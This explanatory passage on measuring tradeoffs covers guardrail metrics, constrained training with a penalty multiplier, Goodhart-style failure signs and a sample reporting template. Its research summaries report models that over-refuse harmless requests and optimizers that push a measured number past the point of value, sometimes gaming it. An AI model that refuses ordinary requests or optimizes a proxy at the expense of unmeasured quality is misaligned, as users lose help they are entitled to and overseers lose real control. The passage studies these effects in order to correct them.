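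Companies that run A/B tests often add such a rule. They name one metric they hope to improve and several *guardrail metrics*, such as crashes or loading time, that mustn't get worse by more than a stated margin. They can check this with the non-inferiority test described earlier. Comparing each release with a fixed older version also helps catch small losses that add up over several releases.

Each extra guardrail also makes a harmless release more likely to fail. If a company has five unrelated guardrails and each test has 80% power, a release that changes none of them passes all five only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 96% power for each test, which takes roughly 70% more data.

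Some AI leaderboards plot results instead of ranking them by one number. ARC Prize, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, plots each system's score against its cost per task. A buyer can rule out any system that costs more and scores lower than another, then decide how much a higher score is worth. The plot doesn't show how long each system takes, and its costs go out of date when prices change.

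### Training under a limit

Developers can also build a limit into training. The program trains the model to increase one reward and penalizes it for exceeding a limit on a second quantity. A multiplier, λ, sets the weight of the penalty. After each batch of examples, λ rises if the model exceeded the limit and falls if it didn't, so developers who set the limit don't have to choose the weight themselves.

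*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to shorten a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning on math problems. A correct answer earns 1 point, and any answer over the token budget loses λ times the fraction by which it exceeds the budget. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a 3,000-token answer loses 0.5λ. Answers within the budget lose nothing. When the team also rewarded brevity below the budget, the model's answers became extremely short and useless. A cap on λ prevents a short wrong answer from scoring higher than a long correct one.

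| Token budget | Average accuracy on four math tests | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no budget | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| 1,750 | 49.1% | 2,410 |
| 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

The largest budget halved token use and lowered accuracy by less than a point, about 0.3 points per 1,000 tokens saved. Reducing the budget from 2,000 to 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points per 1,000 tokens saved. About half of that loss came from one 30-problem contest, so the exact rate is uncertain. Average token use on the tests also exceeded each budget, because the limit applied only to the training problems.

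A limit also depends on an accurate measurement of the rate it restricts. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a small model that reads text and images, with limits of 10% on both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Another model scored the responses. It ranked them well, but on harmless requests it estimated the average chance of refusal at 18% when the true rate was 2%. Because the estimate was 16 points too high, meeting the 10% limit would have required a true refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible. The multiplier for over-refusal therefore kept rising, and the pressure against refusing largely canceled the limit on harm.

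Han corrected the scorer's averages using about 200 labeled responses for each question the scorer answered. Han also had to change the training method, GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. If this rescaling puts two responses to a harmful prompt at +1 and −1 whatever the penalty, raising λ has no effect. The table gives averages over three training runs.

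| Training | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, uncorrected scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, corrected scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The corrected limits cut harmful compliance by nearly half and tripled over-refusal. The formula in "Checking a refusal rate" gives a separation of about 3.6 without limits and 3.4 with them, so the training may mainly have moved the threshold. But the over-refusal figures come from only 100 requests. Han found over-refusal of at most 2% on a set of 400, so the training may have improved separation. The 10% limit applied to training prompts that Han had picked for difficulty, so it doesn't predict the rate on other prompts.

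Changing a limit moves the model along its frontier. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), looser safety limits produced more helpful but less harmless models. Developers with several goals can combine weights and limits. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses chosen weights for some goals and multipliers for those with firm limits.

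Another way to protect the weaker quantity is to reward the lowest score instead of the average. A response that scores 1.0 for safety, 0.9 for honesty and 0.2 for usefulness averages 0.7, but its minimum is 0.2. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a minimum in its reward for harmless prompts, so a refusal's high safety score can't make up for its low usefulness score.

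### Remedies from the formal models

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a weak bonus works only if people are willing to do some work without reward. A machine that maximizes a single number lacks that willingness, and halving its reward changes nothing, because whatever maximizes m also maximizes half of m. Weakening the pressure on a machine requires stopping the optimization earlier or penalizing movement far from the starting point.

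Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest restricting activities that compete for a worker's time, such as personal calls, when rewards for the main work would be unreliable. Similarly, a company could require its assistant to look up the customer's record before every answer, which protects some accuracy even if nobody measures it.

Another of their remedies is to separate the roles. In their model, an employer divides many small tasks between two equally able workers, and the best arrangement gives each task to only one of them. One worker does all the easy-to-measure tasks and gets strong bonuses, while the other does the hard-to-measure ones, with weaker bonuses and a lighter load. The strong bonuses then can't draw effort away from the hard-to-measure work, because the worker who gets them does none of it.

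This works only if the employer can separate the tasks. A company can give password resets to one team and complaints to another, but it can't assign speed and care on the same complaint to different teams. The model also assumes that measurement errors on different tasks are unrelated and that doing one task never makes another easier.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest revising the objective regularly. At each review, a person rewards whichever attributes add the most value per unit of the shared resource. At m = 9.8 and q = 2, lowering m by 0.1 makes room for about 0.44 more of q, so the person should now reward q. At 7.07 each, the trade is one for one and the machine should stop. If nobody intervenes, it will continue to q = 10 and m = 0, which is no better than m = 10 and q = 0.

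They prove that this produces steady improvement only if the reviewer knows what is currently most valuable, the machine changes little between reviews, and the machine doesn't waste the resources it frees. The reviewer must also keep the power to change the goal or stop the machine. If the machine might be wasteful, switching it off immediately is the only policy that guarantees no loss.

Alternatively, the machine could hold every unmeasured attribute steady, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain. In the two-quantity example, it would stop at m = 9.54 with q still at 3. This is difficult because the machine would have to protect attributes nobody has thought to list.

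### Signs that a rule is failing

| Option | How it fails | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers at one point | Developers tune the system for the test conditions | Results drop sharply at a slightly different load |
| Whole curve | Nobody keeps it up to date, or people quote only one end | Old points on the curve, and announcements with one number |
| Floor | The floor becomes a target | Results bunch just above it |
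| Weighted score | Losses move to a quantity outside the score | The score rises along with complaints about something else |
| Weaker pressure | People stop improving the metric and gain nothing elsewhere | The metric slips and the coupled quantity doesn't rise |

Manheim cites an example of a limit becoming a target, which he credits to Steven Shorrock, who writes about human factors. After regulators limited flight crews' working hours, airlines scheduled crews as close to the limit as possible, and some crews may have worked more than before. Repeated testing can also cause bunching. Suppose an assistant's true accuracy is 84% and the floor is 85%. On a test of 500 tickets, it has nearly a 30% chance of passing by luck. With three separate tests, it has about a 65% chance of passing at least one. A company should therefore count every attempt and retest borderline passes on new tickets.

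*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) gives an example of a loss shifting from one quantity to another. To teach a model to recover from harmful reasoning, researchers rewarded it for reasoning harmfully and then giving a safe answer. The answers soon stopped getting safer, but the reward for harmful reasoning continued to influence training. The model's reasoning on harmless requests became more harmful too, its answers became less helpful, and over-refusal got worse.

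A measure meant for audits can also become a target. Manheim describes a phonics check in British schools that helped find children at risk of reading problems. Officials then started using it to grade teachers and schools. A warning sign is an audit score that keeps rising while a new, unannounced check of the same skill shows no improvement. Keeping the audit questions secret or choosing them at random helps, though secret questions can leak and people may consider the process unfair.

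Kennelly (2023), in *Performance Tip of the Week #70*, advises Google's engineers that making measurements more precise soon takes more effort than it is worth. If nobody would change a decision because of the result, the company can measure less often or use a smaller sample. Kennelly also warns that the choice of units can make a real improvement look like a loss. When a data-processing system skips data it doesn't need, it uses fewer computing resources per record but may use more per byte.

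### A one-page reporting template

The entries below are for the invented support assistant, as the company considers replacing Q with R.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Replace configuration Q with R, which spends less computing time on each ticket |
| Reported metric | Tickets per hour per server at full load: 60 before, 70 after |
| Coupled quantity | Answers that experts judge correct: 94% before, 88% after |
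| Why they are linked | Both depend on computing time per ticket |
| Test | The same 1,000 recent tickets for both; experts didn't know which configuration wrote each answer |
| Disagreements | Only Q was right on 80 tickets, only R on 20 |
| Uncertainty | Fall in accuracy: 4.1 to 7.9 points. Accuracy of R: 86% to 90% (95% intervals) |
| Exchange rate | 0.6 accuracy points per extra ticket an hour |
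| Alternatives | P: 40 tickets, 96%. S: 90 tickets, 84%. T: 100 tickets, 70% |
| Rule, and who set it | The fastest configuration with at least 85% accuracy, and no tickets sent to any below that. Set by the head of support before the test |
| Who bears the loss | About 60 more customers in every 1,000 get a wrong answer |
| Other quantities | Customers who write again: 8% before, 11% after. Tickets passed to staff: 12% both times |
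| Weakest group | Spanish tickets: 86% correct with R, but only 120 tested, so the true figure could be below 85% |
| Pressure | No bonuses depend on either number; engineers don't see the test tickets |
| Cost of the test | 2,000 answers at three minutes each, or 100 hours of expert time |
| Decision | Use R for English tickets. Keep Q for Spanish until a larger test is complete |
| Next review | In three months, or sooner if more than 12% of customers write again. Compare with Q as well as the latest version |
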